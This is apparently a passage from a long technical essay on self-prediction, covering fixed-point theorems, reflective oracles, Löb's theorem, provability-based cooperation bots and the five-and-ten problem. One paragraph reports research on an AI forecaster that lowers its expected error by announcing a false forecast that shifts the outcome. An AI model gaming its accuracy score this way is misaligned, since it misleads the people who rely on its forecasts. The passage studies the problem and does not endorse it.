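Suppose the predictor simulates the agent, the simulated agent consults a simulated predictor, and so on, until the tenth predictor runs out of time and answers 0. The constant programs give their usual outputs. The copying program passes the default all the way up, so it takes both boxes and gets $1,000. With a default of 1, it would have got $1,000,000. The contrary program reverses the answer at every level. With ten predictors, the actual prediction is 1 and the agent takes both boxes, for $1,001,000. With eleven, the prediction is 0 and the agent takes one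 empty box. (Stopping the simulation at random removes the dependence on a fixed depth.)

The default leads to a correct prediction for the copying program, and the time limit selects one of the two solutions that the equations allow. For the contrary program, the prediction is wrong at every depth. The time limit makes both programs halt, but we have to drop the requirement that the predictor is always right.

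## Restoring a solution with probabilities

The contrary program may defeat its predictor only because the predictor can give just two answers. A weather forecaster can say that the chance of rain is 50% instead of choosing between "rain" and "no rain". If a prediction can be any probability from 0 to 1, the contrary program and its predictor have a solution.

Let p be the predicted probability that the agent outputs 1, and let h(p) be the probability that the agent does output 1 after reading p. The prediction is correct if h(p) = p, so the correct predictions are the fixed points of h. The simplest probabilistic contrary program outputs 1 with probability 1 − p, so its only correct prediction is p = ½, the solution of p = 1 − p.

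### Forecasts that people react to

Social scientists used this idea long before anyone applied it to programs. They asked whether a published forecast of human behaviour can be correct when people may read it and change their plans. In 1954, Grunberg and Modigliani studied this question for market prices in *The Predictability of Social Events*, and Herbert Simon studied it for election polls. According to *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (Palacio-Vera, 2023), both studies found that a correct public forecast exists if the variables are bounded and depend on each other continuously.

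Suppose farmers plant more of a crop when they expect a higher price, so that a forecast of x dollars leads to an actual price of 12 − x/2 dollars. A forecast of $10 leads to a price of $7, and a forecast of $6 leads to a price of $9, but a forecast of $8 leads to a price of $8.

The correct forecast depends on how far people believe it. If the farmers expected $4 before the forecast and now expect the average of $4 and the forecast x, the price becomes 11 − x/4, and the correct forecast is $8.80. Palacio-Vera points out that forecasters therefore need to know a great deal about their audience, and may never find the correct forecast even if one exists.

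Continuity can also fail. In *On the predictability of economic events*, Jordan (1980) continued Grunberg and Modigliani's work with a model of exchange under uncertainty. He found that even in otherwise well-behaved economies, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless it uses only a very narrow class of data.

Palacio-Vera's own model contains "hermits", who do the opposite of what they expect most others to do, and "trackers", who do the same. His examples are traffic jams for hermits and bank runs for trackers. They resemble the contrary and copying programs, but a crowd of hermits can make a forecast correct without anyone choosing at random. Suppose each driver takes the motorway if the forecast share of drivers on it is below a personal limit, and these limits are spread evenly from 0% to 100%. If the forecast is 50%, the half of the drivers with limits above 50%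 take the motorway, as forecast. A single agent can't split this way, so it needs probabilities.

A forecaster may also have a reason not to announce the correct forecast. Treutlein and Hudson, in *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, consider an AI forecaster that maximises a score for accuracy while its forecasts influence the outcome. Suppose that an event happens with probability h(p) = ⅛ + ¾p if the forecast is p, and that the forecaster minimises its expected squared error. The only correct forecast is ½, which has an expected squared error of 0.25. A forecast of 1 is false, since the event then happens with probability 0.875, but its expected squared error is only 0.125 because it makes the event easier to predict.

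### Brouwer's theorem

Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon all relied on L. E. J. Brouwer's theorem that every continuous function from a non-empty, compact, convex set to itself has a fixed point. In a space with finitely many dimensions, a set is compact if it is bounded and includes its boundary. It is convex if it contains the whole line segment between any two of its points.

Because h(p) is a probability, h(0) is at least 0 and h(1) is at most 1. The difference h(p) − p is therefore zero or positive at p = 0 and zero or negative at p = 1. If h is continuous, the difference must be zero for some p from 0 to 1, so h(p) = p has a solution.

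The theorem needs all of its conditions. The function x + 1 has no fixed point on the whole number line, which is unbounded. The function (x + 1)/2 has none on the numbers strictly between 0 and 1, because its only fixed point is the boundary point 1, which is excluded. A circle without its interior is compact but not convex, and a quarter turn moves every point on it.

The set {0, 1} fails only the convexity condition. It is compact, and every function on two separate points is continuous, but it contains nothing between 0 and 1. The contrary program has no solution because of this gap. Allowing probabilities adds the values between 0 and 1, which makes the set convex.

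Philosophers later disputed Simon's use of the theorem, for example in *Self-defeating predictions and the fixed-point theorem* (1982). One objection is that Simon treated discrete quantities as continuous. An election has a whole number of votes, so a forecast can't take every value between two results.

In a large election, this makes little difference if people react gradually. If raising the forecast by one vote changes the result by at most one vote, then some forecast is wrong by at most one vote, by the same argument as for probabilities. But with only one voter, an error of one vote is the largest possible error, and if that voter is the contrary program, every definite forecast is wrong.

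### Jumps and Kakutani's theorem

A fixed point can also exist when an agent reacts abruptly. Consider a contrary program that outputs 1 if p is below ½ and 0 if p is above ½. No prediction in either range is correct, so the only possible fixed point is p = ½. It is a fixed point only if the program outputs 1 exactly half the time there. If the program always outputs 1 at p = ½, then h(½) = 1, and if it always outputs 0, then h(½) = 0, so neither version has a fixed point.

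Shizuo Kakutani extended Brouwer's theorem in 1941 to cover jumps like this one. His theorem concerns a function φ that assigns a set of permitted values to each point x, and it guarantees a point x that belongs to its own set φ(x). It assumes the following:

- The points x form a non-empty, compact, convex set, and the permitted values lie in the same set.
- Each φ(x) is non-empty and convex.
- φ has a closed graph. This means that if a sequence of points converges to x, and permitted values for those points converge to y, then y is permitted at x.

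For the contrary program, φ(p) is {1} when p < ½ and {0} when p > ½. The closed graph condition requires φ(½) to contain both 1 and 0, because p can approach ½ from either side. Convexity then requires φ(½) to contain every value between them. So at p = ½ the program may output 1 with any probability, and p = ½ is the only fixed point.

At ½, the program allows every probability, and we choose the one that makes the prediction correct. The table compares the four programs. Its copying program outputs 1 if p is above ½, outputs 0 if p is below ½, and may randomise between the two at ½.

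| Program | Correct predictions from 0 and 1 | Correct probabilities p |
|---|---|---|
| Constant 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Constant 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Copying | 0 and 1 | 0, ½ and 1 |
| Contrary | none | ½ |

Allowing probabilities gives the contrary program a solution, but it also adds solutions for the copying program. If the copying program outputs 1 with the predicted probability p, every value of p is a correct prediction.

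An intervention replaces an equation with a constant, which is continuous, so a fixed point still exists if the other equations are continuous or may mix at their jumps. However, the number of fixed points can change. In the earlier example, an agent copies a report and forecasts it, and the report is 1 if the forecast and the act differ. Now let the forecast be 1 with probability s, where s must equal the probability that the report is 1. Under do(A = 1), which previously had no solution, s = 1 − s, so s = ½. Under do(A = 0), s = s, so every probability is a solution. The agent can now calculate an expected payoff for act 1, but still not for act 0 if the payoff depends on the report.

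### Reflective oracles

So far, the agent has simply received the number p. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) shows how programs can get such predictions about themselves and each other. These programs can flip coins and query an oracle, a device that gives answers without having to compute them. Each query is whether a program M outputs 1 with probability above some fraction q, and M may itself query the oracle.

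For programs that halt with 0 or 1, an oracle O is reflective if it follows these rules:

- If M outputs 1 with probability above q, O(M, q) is 1.
- If M outputs 1 with probability below q, O(M, q) is 0.
- If the probability is exactly q, O(M, q) may be 0, 1 or random.

Each random answer is independent of the others, even if the question is the same.

The contrary program is M = 1 − O(M, ½). Let r be the probability that the oracle answers 1, so M outputs 1 with probability 1 − r. If 1 − r were above ½, the first rule would make r = 1, and M would never output 1. If it were below ½, the second rule would make r = 0, and M would always output 1. Both cases are contradictory, so r = ½. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) points out that every reflective oracle must answer 1 with probability ½ here.

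The copying program M = O(M, ½) outputs 1 with probability r. The first rule applies if r = 1, the second if r = 0, and the third, which allows the oracle to randomise, if r = ½. So three values of r are consistent, and the definition doesn't determine which one holds.

The same argument works for probabilities other than ½. If the contrary program queries a probability of 0.9 instead, it outputs 1 with probability 0.9.

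A program can also estimate its own probability of outputting 1 by asking the oracle to compare it with ½, then with ¼ or ¾, and so on. But it cannot learn from finitely many answers that the probability is exactly ½. If it could, a program whose only fixed point was ½ could be changed to always output 1 in that case, and would then have no fixed point. This is why the oracle's freedom in how it answers at equality is enough to guarantee a fixed point.

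Fallenstein and colleagues designed the oracle for agents playing games. Suppose a player has two acts, 0 and 1, with expected utilities u(0) and u(1) between 0 and 1. Let E be a program that outputs 1 with probability (u(1) − u(0) + 1)/2, which is above ½ exactly when act 1 is better. The player then chooses act O(E, ½). This choice always maximizes expected utility, and it may be random if the two acts are equally good.

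They prove that players who choose this way are in a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can do better by changing only their own strategy. Conversely, for every Nash equilibrium there is a reflective oracle that produces it. The two drivers who want to drive on the same side of the road have three equilibria, which match the copying program's three answers: both drive on the left, both drive on the right, or each chooses a side at random.

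### Why a reflective oracle exists

The oracle has to answer infinitely many questions consistently, including questions about programs that ask it further questions. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that this is possible by describing a candidate oracle with two tables. The first lists the probability that the oracle answers 1 to each question, and the second lists the probability that each program outputs 1. The proof then goes as follows:

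1. Update the first table using the second. The new entry for (M, q) is 1 if M's probability is above q and 0 if it is below q. If they are equal, the new entry can be any number from 0 to 1.
2. Update the second table by looking one step ahead. If M halts with 0 or 1, its new entry is that output. If M flips a fair coin, its new entry is the average of the entries for the two programs that it could become. If M consults the oracle, the first table gives the weights for this average.
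3. All possible pairs of tables form a compact, convex set. The pairs that the update permits also form a convex set, and the update has a closed graph.
4. By Kakutani's theorem, some pair of tables is among its own permitted updates. Its first table describes a reflective oracle.

Because the tables are infinite, step 4 uses Ky Fan's infinite-dimensional version of the theorem.

The proof also covers programs that may run forever. Suppose M outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.5, and otherwise never halts. Its entry in the second table can be any number from 0.3 to 0.5. If M never halts, any entry from 0 to 1 is possible. The least fixed point leaves such a program's output undefined, whereas the oracle answers as if the program output 1 with some definite probability.

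### Computing a reflective oracle in the limit

No program can compute a reflective oracle exactly, or even approximate its answer probabilities to arbitrary precision. If one could, a contrary program M could estimate, to within ⅓, the probability that O(M, ½) is 1, and then output the opposite of the more likely answer. Because M uses no randomness, the oracle would have to predict its output with certainty, and the prediction would be wrong.

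Leike and colleagues prove that some reflective oracle is limit-computable, meaning that a program can produce a sequence of estimates that converges to each answer probability, although we never know how close the current estimate is. At stage k, their program builds partial oracles that answer only the first k questions, with probabilities that are multiples of 1/2^k. Running each relevant program for k steps is enough to check whether a partial oracle has broken a rule so far. There are finitely many partial oracles at each stage, and the existence of a full reflective oracle guarantees an infinite sequence of them in which each refines the one before. The program searches for such a sequence.

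*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) extends this result from programs that output 0 or 1 to programs with any finite number of possible outputs. It also shows that some reflective oracles are not limit-computable, because an oracle can assign any probabilities to a program that never halts, and those probabilities can encode information that no program could compute.

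We can't simply replace the oracle with an estimate, because a contrary program could calculate the estimate too. The estimates converge to the right answers for programs that consult the oracle itself, but not for programs that read the estimates.

Another difficulty is that all players have to use the same oracle. If one driver's oracle selects the equilibrium in which both drive on the left, and the other's selects the one in which both drive on the right, they crash, even though both oracles are reflective. Wyeth and colleagues find this assumption hard to justify for separate players, but more sensible for one agent that predicts itself, which can use a single oracle for its beliefs about itself and its environment. They use this approach to construct an agent that doesn't know its own strategy when it chooses each action, but has consistent beliefs about that strategy. *Embedded Universal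 Predictive Intelligence* (2025) defines a related oracle for predicting a universe that contains agents who consult the same oracle, and proves that such an oracle exists.

### Is it enough to be right half the time?

Someone could object that probabilities change the problem, because the original predictor had to match the act every time, while the new one only has to give the correct probability. If the new predictor must also predict what the contrary program will do, it is right only half the time.

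If a predictor announces a probability p and then guesses 1 with probability p, it can't guess this program's output correctly more than half the time. If p is below ½, the program outputs 1, so the guess is right with probability p. If p is above ½, the program outputs 0, so the guess is right with probability 1 − p. Both probabilities are less than ½. At p = ½, the guess is right half the time.

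A dishonest predictor can do better by announcing 0.4 and privately guessing 1. Its private guess will always be right, but its public prediction is false, so this doesn't show that a predictor can tell the agent the truth.

The reply also assumes that the agent sees the probability but not the guess. Suppose Newcomb's predictor announces a probability of ½ that the agent will take one box, and fills the large box if its guess is one box. If the boxes are opaque and the contrary program reads only the announcement, the act and the guess are independent, and the average payoff is $500,500. If the boxes are transparent, the program reads the guess from the large box and does the opposite, so every guess is wrong. The program still takes one box half the time, so the announced probability is correct and the average payoff is unchanged.

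If the copying program reads the same transparent box, every guess is right. Like the contrary program, it takes one box half the time, so the announced probability of ½ is again correct. The announced probability can therefore be correct whether the predictor's guesses are always right or always wrong. Newcomb's problem depends on the prediction matching the act, and probabilities restore a solution for the contrary program only by dropping that requirement.

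## Replacing simulation with proof

A predictor that runs an agent's program may never get an answer, because the agent may be running the predictor. But we can often tell what a program will do without running it. For example, we don't have to try every whole number to know that a program that doubles them will never output 7. If the agent and the predictor look for proofs about each other instead of running each other, equations for which simulation would never finish can have a definite solution.

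### The box and Löb's theorem

Peano arithmetic, or PA, is a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. Because we can number programs and proofs, PA can express claims about what a program outputs and about what PA itself proves. Logicians write □A, read "box A", for the claim that PA proves A. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* lists three facts about the box:

- If PA proves A, then PA proves □A.
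- PA proves that if □(A → B) and □A, then □B.
- PA proves that if □A, then □□A.

The list does not include □A → A, the claim that A is true if PA proves it. We may believe this for every A, but PA can prove it only in special cases. In 1952, the logician Leon Henkin asked what follows if a sentence is equivalent to its own provability. Martin Löb answered three years later with a more general theorem: if PA proves □A → A, then PA proves A.

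The proof uses a sentence L that PA proves equivalent to □L → A. Such a sentence exists for much the same reason that a program can use its own source code.

1. PA proves L → (□L → A). By the first two facts, PA also proves □L → (□□L → □A).
2. By the third fact, PA proves □L → □□L. So PA proves □L → □A.
3. We assumed that PA proves □A → A. So PA proves □L → A.
4. But □L → A is equivalent to L, so PA proves L. By the first fact, PA then proves □L.
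5. From □L and □L → A, PA proves A.

If A is the sentence 0 = 1, then □A → A is equivalent to the claim that PA is consistent. So if PA could prove its own consistency, it would prove 0 = 1. This is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which limits what a predictor can prove about an agent that consults it.

### A fixed point for every boxed equation

Dick de Jongh and Giovanni Sambin independently proved the main theorem about self-reference and the box in 1975. Suppose F(p) is a formula built from p, the box and ordinary logical connectives, and every p in it is inside a box. Then there is a sentence B, which does not refer to itself, such that PA proves B ↔ F(B). For any other solution C, PA proves B ↔ C. There are algorithms that compute B. Boolos (2010), in *The fixed point theorem*, considers the theorem the most striking application of modal logic, the logic of operators such as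 the box, to the study of provability.

Evaluating a sentence at levels numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on shows why the box has this effect. At each level, □A is true exactly when A is true at every lower level. Level 0 has no lower levels, so every boxed sentence is true there. PA proves a sentence with no other variables exactly when it is true at every level. If PA proves only true statements, such a sentence is actually true exactly when it is true at all sufficiently high levels.

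| Equation | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 and above | Solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A ↔ □A | true | true | true | 0 = 0 |
| A ↔ ¬□A | false | true | true | "PA is consistent" |
| A ↔ □¬A | true | false | false | "PA is inconsistent" |

We can fill in each row from left to right because a boxed sentence depends only on lower levels. An acyclic model has exactly one solution for the same reason. To know that a cyclic model is simple, we have to examine what its equations do, but here we only have to check where the boxes are. With several variables, every cycle must pass through at least one box. Replacing an equation with a constant cannot create a cycle without a box, so there is still exactly one solution after any intervention.

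Uniqueness depends on requiring PA to prove the equation. If PA is consistent, then 0 = 1 is false and unprovable, so it makes A ↔ □A true. But PA cannot prove this equivalence without proving its own consistency, so 0 = 1 does not count as a solution.

### A predictor that looks for proofs

Let A be the claim that the agent takes one box in Newcomb's problem. Suppose the agent can see whether the large box is full, and the predictor fills it if and only if PA proves A, so P = □A.

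| Program | Equation | Does PA prove A? | What the agent does | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant 1 | A is true | yes | takes one full box | $1,000,000 |
| Constant 0 | A is false | no | takes both boxes | $1,000 |
| Copying | A ↔ □A | yes | takes one full box | $1,000,000 |
| Contrary | A ↔ ¬□A | no | takes one empty box | $0 |

For the copying program, PA proves □A → A from the agent's code, so PA also proves A by Löb's theorem. The predictor fills the box and the agent takes it.

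For the contrary program, suppose PA proved A. Then it would also prove □A, and therefore ¬A, so it would be inconsistent. If PA is consistent, it does not prove A, and A is true for that reason. The predictor leaves the box empty, the agent takes only that box, and the prediction is wrong. We can predict the act correctly because we assume PA is consistent. A predictor that used PA plus this assumption as an axiom, a system known as PA+1, would also be right about this agent. However, it would be wrong about an agent that did the opposite of whatever it predicted.

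The results also depend on what the predictor does when it finds no proof. Suppose it looks for a proof that the agent will take *both* boxes, and fills the large box unless it finds one. The copying program then has the equation ¬A ↔ □¬A. Löb's theorem implies that PA proves ¬A, so the agent takes both boxes and gets $1,000. The contrary program has the equation A ↔ □¬A, so it also takes both boxes. But PA cannot prove that it will, so the large box is full and the agent gets $1,001,000. The solution is unique for each predictor, but the problem's description doesn't specify which of these predictors is used.

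An agent can also use proof to forecast a report that depends on its act. In the earlier example, the report is 1 exactly when the forecast and the act differ. Suppose the agent forecasts 1 exactly when PA proves that the report will be 1. Under do(A = 0), the report equals the forecast, and both are 1. Under do(A = 1), the report is the opposite of the forecast, so the report is 1 and the forecast is 0. Each act has exactly one result, although the forecast is wrong when the act is 1. Without an intervention, the theorem doesn't apply, because this agent's act copies the report, so the act and the report depend on each other without a box.

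### Cooperation by proof

The best-known use of Löb's theorem in decision theory concerns the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect. They get 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets nothing. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does.

Suppose each player submits a program that can read the other program's source code. Several economists and computer scientists have proposed a program that cooperates if and only if its opponent's code is identical to its own. Two copies cooperate, and neither player could gain by submitting a different program. But Critch (2016) points out in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* that this arrangement is fragile, because adding a comment to one copy is enough to make the other defect.

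*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) studies a more flexible program called FairBot, which cooperates if and only if PA proves that its opponent will cooperate with it. If PA proves only true statements, no opponent can exploit FairBot by defecting while FairBot cooperates.

Two FairBots cooperate with each other, which isn't obvious because mutual cooperation and mutual defection both seem consistent. Let A and B be the claims that the first and second FairBot cooperate. Their equations are A ↔ □B and B ↔ □A. If PA proves "A and B", then it proves each of them, so both programs cooperate and "A and B" is true. This reasoning can be carried out in PA, so by Löb's theorem PA proves "A and B". The proof also works if the programs are written in different programming languages, and even if they use different axioms, as long as the axioms have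 enough in common.

FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, although it could get 3 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues therefore define PrudentBot, which cooperates if it can prove both of the following:

- PA proves that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot.
- PA+1 proves that the opponent defects against a program that always defects.

PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot, but defects against the program that always cooperates. It needs PA+1 because FairBot defects against a constant defector only if there is no proof that the defector cooperates, and PA cannot prove that no such proof exists. PrudentBot also has to check how its opponent acts towards a constant defector, because an agent of this kind that checks only how its opponent acts towards itself cannot provably cooperate with FairBot and also defect against the program that always cooperates.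 PA would prove that both opponents cooperate with such an agent, so the agent would have to treat them the same way.

Barasz and colleagues contrast their approach with earlier work that looked for fixed points of strategies that depend on each other's outputs. There were often several fixed points or none, so that work did not give an algorithm. The provability operator removes this ambiguity, but a real program can't search through infinitely many proofs. Critch proves a version of Löb's theorem for agents with limited resources, and Barasz and colleagues note that two FairBots with a limit on proof length still cooperate if the limit is high enough. They present their results as showing that this form of cooperation is possible, and warn that the necessary computations might be intractably long.

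### Writing a decision problem as formulas

FairBot's rule is fixed in advance. To choose between acts, an agent needs to know what each one would lead to. cousin_it (2017), in *Using modal fixed points to formalize logical causality*, proposes a way to define this in provability logic. (cousin_it is the pseudonym of Vladimir Slepnev, who first proved that two FairBots cooperate.)

In the simplest version, A is the claim that the agent acts, and O is the claim that a desired outcome occurs. The agent acts exactly if PA proves that acting implies the outcome, so A ↔ □(A → O). The outcome may depend on the act:

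| Outcome O | Does the agent act? | Does the outcome occur? |
|---|---|---|
| always true | yes | yes |
| always false | no | no |
| A | yes | yes |
| ¬A | no | yes |

The agent gets the outcome whenever the outcome is possible. The third row is Newcomb's problem with an accurate predictor, where A means taking one box and O means that the large box is full. If the predictor uses proof instead, so that O is □A, the agent still takes one box.

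With more acts and outcomes, the agent finds every sentence of the form "if I take act a, outcome o occurs" that PA can prove. It then takes the act with the best proven outcome, or a default act if it finds no proofs. The formulas for the agent's acts contain the outcomes only inside boxes, so the agent can reason about the environment but not run it. The formulas for the outcomes can contain the acts outside boxes, so the environment can run the agent. When we substitute the outcome formulas into the agent's formulas, every cycle passes through a box, so the fixed-point theorem gives exactly one solution.

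On this proposal, "if the agent did a, outcome o would follow" means that PA proves that the act implies the outcome. Unlike do(A = a), this changes no equations. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) argues that this makes it unnecessary to locate the agent in its environment. If another player is running the same program written in different code, we don't have to mark it as a copy, because a proof about the environment can establish that the two outputs match. In a Prisoner's Dilemma against such a player, the agent can prove that cooperating yields 2 and defecting yields 1, so it cooperates.

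### The five-and-ten problem

A false claim implies anything, so if an agent does not take an action, every implication that begins "if the agent takes this action" is vacuously true. An agent that compares actions using these implications can therefore make bad choices based on valid proofs.

Suppose an agent can take either $5 or $10. Let S be the sentence "If the agent takes $5, it gets $5, and if it takes $10, it gets $0." Suppose the agent first looks for a proof of S, and takes the $5 if it finds one. *Thoughts on the 5-10 Problem* discusses the resulting argument in terms of boxes:

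1. If PA proves S, the agent takes the $5.
2. The first half of S is then true because taking $5 pays $5. The second half is true because the agent does not take the $10.
3. So if PA proves S, S is true. PA can prove this by inspecting the agent's code.
4. By Löb's theorem, PA proves S.

The agent finds the proof and takes the $5. PA hasn't proved anything false, because S is true of an agent that takes the $5, but S is true only because the agent acts on it.

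cousin_it (2012), in *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*, gives a complete program that fails this way. The agent gets 5 for act 1 and 10 for anything else. It receives a proof from a separate program, checks that the proof is valid, and takes whichever act the proof shows to be best. The separate program searches only for a proof that act 1 pays 5 and that no other act pays more. By Löb's theorem, it finds one, so the agent takes act 1.

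cousin_it points out that this can happen by accident, without a malicious proof searcher. Suppose the environment performs a long calculation before it pays the 10. The ordinary proof that the other act is better must include this calculation, but the self-fulfilling proof can omit it. An agent that begins with the acts likely to have the shortest proofs may therefore find the self-fulfilling proof first.

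### Avoiding the bad proof

Soares and Fallenstein describe one solution, an algorithm that looks for a proof that some act leads to the best outcome, then for a proof that some act leads to the next best, and so on. It takes the first act for which it finds such a proof.

In the five-and-ten problem, this agent first looks for an act that pays $10. PA easily proves that taking the $10 does. If the agent first found a proof that taking the $5 pays $10, it would take the $5 and get only $5, so PA would have proved something false. So if PA proves only true statements, the agent takes the $10 and never acts on a proof that taking the $10 pays nothing.

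PA may still prove strange implications about the other act. If the agent checks the $10 first, PA can prove that the agent will take it, and therefore that taking the $5 would also pay $10. This is harmless because the agent already gets the best outcome.

Another solution is the chicken rule. Before doing anything else, the agent looks for a proof that it will not take some act. If it finds one, it takes that act. A proof that the agent won't take the $10 would make it take the $10, and PA could prove this too, so PA would be inconsistent. If PA is consistent, then, it cannot prove that the agent will avoid any particular act. It also cannot prove S, because PA proves that taking the $10 pays $10, so a proof of S would imply that the agent doesn't take it.

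These solutions are closely related. In a comment on cousin_it's post, abramdemski notes that searching for the best outcomes first contains an implicit chicken rule. An agent that could prove it would not take an act could also prove that the act had the best possible outcome, so it would want to take the act. Benson-Tilsen shows in *UDT with Known Search Order* that, for a class of simple agents in a predictable environment, playing chicken is the only way to guarantee optimal behaviour.

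Searching for the best outcomes first can still fail when payoffs depend on what PA proves. Suppose a blue box pays $5, and a red box pays $10 unless PA proves that the agent won't take it, in which case it pays nothing. A proof in PA that taking the red box pays $10 would show that if the agent takes it, PA does not prove otherwise. Equivalently, if PA proves that the agent won't take the red box, the agent won't take it. By Löb's theorem, PA would then prove that the agent won't take the red box. But the agent would take it on finding a proof that it pays $10, so no such proof exists if PA proves only true statements. The agent therefore takes the blue box. PA never proves that the agent won't take the red box, so the red box contained $10.

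### What provable implication doesn't explain

These methods stop an agent from acting on a bad implication, but they don't explain what makes a counterfactual true. If the agent takes the $10, then "if it takes the $5, it gets a million dollars" is a true implication. The chicken rule makes it unprovable in PA, but a stronger system that can prove what the agent does can also prove the implication. It would be odd if the consequences of taking the $5 depended on which axioms an observer adopted.

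The problem is easier to see when we evaluate somebody else's choice. Soares and Fallenstein consider a program that always outputs "Low", where "High" is worth 3, "Medium" 2 and "Low" 1. PA proves that the program never outputs "Medium", and therefore that if it outputs "Medium", it gets 3. A search for the best outcome may then return "Medium". The chicken rule doesn't help, because the program being evaluated doesn't follow it. Soares and Fallenstein ask whether it makes sense to say what would happen if this program chose "High", and whether a rock with "Low" written on it is an agent.

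*Third-person counterfactuals* identifies conditions under which searching for the best outcomes first is optimal, but finds that these conditions don't cover every case where we would expect it to be optimal. The remaining difficulty is that PA may prove too little about an act for the agent to evaluate it. In the five-and-ten problem, by contrast, PA proves too much about an act the agent doesn't take.

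*A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* constructs an agent that defeats a version of the idea that real consequences can be told from vacuous ones by their shorter proofs. A simple example suggests the idea. Proving that taking the $5 pays $5 requires only looking at the environment, while proving that it pays a million dollars requires first proving that the agent won't take it.

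Replacing proofs with probabilities doesn't avoid the difficulty either. An agent could compare the expected payoffs conditional on each act, but this expectation is undefined for any act the agent is certain it won't take, because that act has probability zero. Soares and Fallenstein conclude that we would need to know which laws of logic to suspend when supposing that a deterministic program outputs something it does not, and they are not sure that this question has a meaningful answer.

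## Taking the limit of repeated simulation

The equations A = g(P) and P = A can also be shorthand for a process. We start with some prediction, let the agent respond to it, make the response the new prediction, and repeat. If the values settle, we take A and P to be the values they settle on. This is the update-rule reading of cyclic models from the first section. *From Ordinary Differential Equations to Structural Causal Models* (Mooij, Janzing and Schölkopf, 2013) lists several works that use it.

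### Iterating the four programs

If the agent and the predictor take turns, each prediction is g applied to the one before.

| Program | Starting from 0 | Starting from 1 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant 1 | 0, 1, 1, 1, … | 1, 1, 1, 1, … | 1 |
| Constant 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0, … | 1, 0, 0, 0, … | 0 |
| Copying | 0, 0, 0, 0, … | 1, 1, 1, 1, … | the starting value |
| Contrary | 0, 1, 0, 1, … | 1, 0, 1, 0, … | none |

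Repeated simulation gives the copying program a definite value because it starts from a definite initial guess, whereas the iteration that computes the least fixed point starts from "undefined". But the value is only that initial guess.

The contrary program's output alternates forever, but its average over time tends to ½ whichever value it starts from. This average equals the correct probabilistic prediction, even though the prediction made in each round is wrong. With transparent boxes, the agent's average payoff is $500,500, the same as when the predictor guessed at random.

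The outcome can also depend on the timing of updates. Suppose the copying program starts with act 0 and prediction 1. If the agent and the predictor update simultaneously, each using the other's last value, they swap values forever, but they agree after one update if they take turns. The equations A = P and P = A are the same for both schedules.

### When repetition finds the solution

As mentioned earlier, Banach's theorem guarantees that a contraction f on a complete space has exactly one fixed point. It also guarantees that x, f(x), f(f(x)), … converges to this point from every x, so the starting point doesn't matter. (A contraction shrinks every distance to at most κ times its size, for some κ below 1. In a complete space, any sequence whose members get arbitrarily close to one another has a limit.) The proof goes as follows:

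1. Let d be the distance from x to f(x). Each later step is at most κ times as long as the one before, so the lengths are at most d, κd, κ²d and so on.
2. All the steps after the first n add up to at most κⁿd/(1 − κ), which shrinks to zero. The sequence therefore has a limit.
3. Since f moves nearby points to nearby points, applying f to the limit gives the limit of the same sequence without its first element. This is the same point, so the limit is a fixed point.
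4. The distance between two fixed points would be at most κ times itself, so it must be zero.

Suppose an agent outputs 1 with probability 0.8 − 0.5p when the prediction is p. Starting from 0, the predictions are 0, 0.8, 0.4, 0.6, 0.5 and so on. They approach 0.533, and each is half as far from that limit as the one before.

Now suppose the probability is 1.25 − 1.5p, limited to the range 0 to 1. There is still only one correct prediction, 0.5. But a predictor that starts at 0.6 moves to 0.35, 0.725 and 0.1625, with each error 1.5 times as large as the last. It then moves to 1 and 0, and keeps alternating between them. A linear equation of this kind has exactly one solution unless its slope is 1, but repetition converges from every start only if the slope is strictly between −1 and 1.

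A predictor that moves only halfway from its old prediction to the agent's response would converge to the solution. Starting from 0.6, its next predictions are 0.475, 0.506 and 0.498. So whether the process converges depends on how the predictor updates as well as on the equation p = 1.25 − 1.5p.

### Stopping at random

A real program can't take infinitely many steps, but it can stop at random. Suppose a program outputs 1 with a small probability e, and otherwise runs a fresh simulation of itself and responds to the result. The chance that it reaches at least n levels of simulation is (1 − e)ⁿ, which shrinks to zero as n grows, so it halts with probability 1. The average number of levels is (1 − e)/e, or 99 if e is 0.01.

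Let r be the probability that the program outputs 1. The simulation runs the same program, so it also outputs 1 with probability r. If the program does the opposite of its simulation, then r = e + (1 − e)(1 − r), so r = 1/(2 − e). If it copies its simulation, then r = e + (1 − e)r, so r = 1. The table compares these results with those for a program that outputs 0 when it stops.

| Response to the simulation | r with default 1 | r with default 0 |
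|---|---|---|
| Opposite | 1/(2 − e) | (1 − e)/(2 − e) |
| Copy | 1 | 0 |

As e shrinks, the contrary program's probability tends to ½ with either default. With a fixed maximum depth, its output depended on whether that depth was odd or even, but random stopping averages over the depths. The copying program's output equals the default for every e above 0. If e is exactly 0, its equation becomes r = r, which every probability solves, so the limit is determined by the default rather than by the original equation.

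This method gives exactly one value of r for any program that reads the output of a single simulation. Suppose the program outputs 1 with probability a after a simulated 0 and with probability b after a simulated 1. Then r equals a constant plus (1 − e)(b − a)r. The slope has absolute value at most 1 − e, so Banach's theorem applies. The unstable response 1.25 − 1.5p can't arise here because the agent would need the value of p, and one simulation gives it only a 0 or a 1.

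An agent could estimate p by running several simulations, but then it might never halt. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) considers programs that stop with probability e and otherwise simulate two programs of the same kind, so each simulation starts 2(1 − e) more on average. If e is below ½, this average is above 1, and the chance of ever halting is at most e/(1 − e), which is about 11% for e = 0.1.

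### Cooperation by simulation

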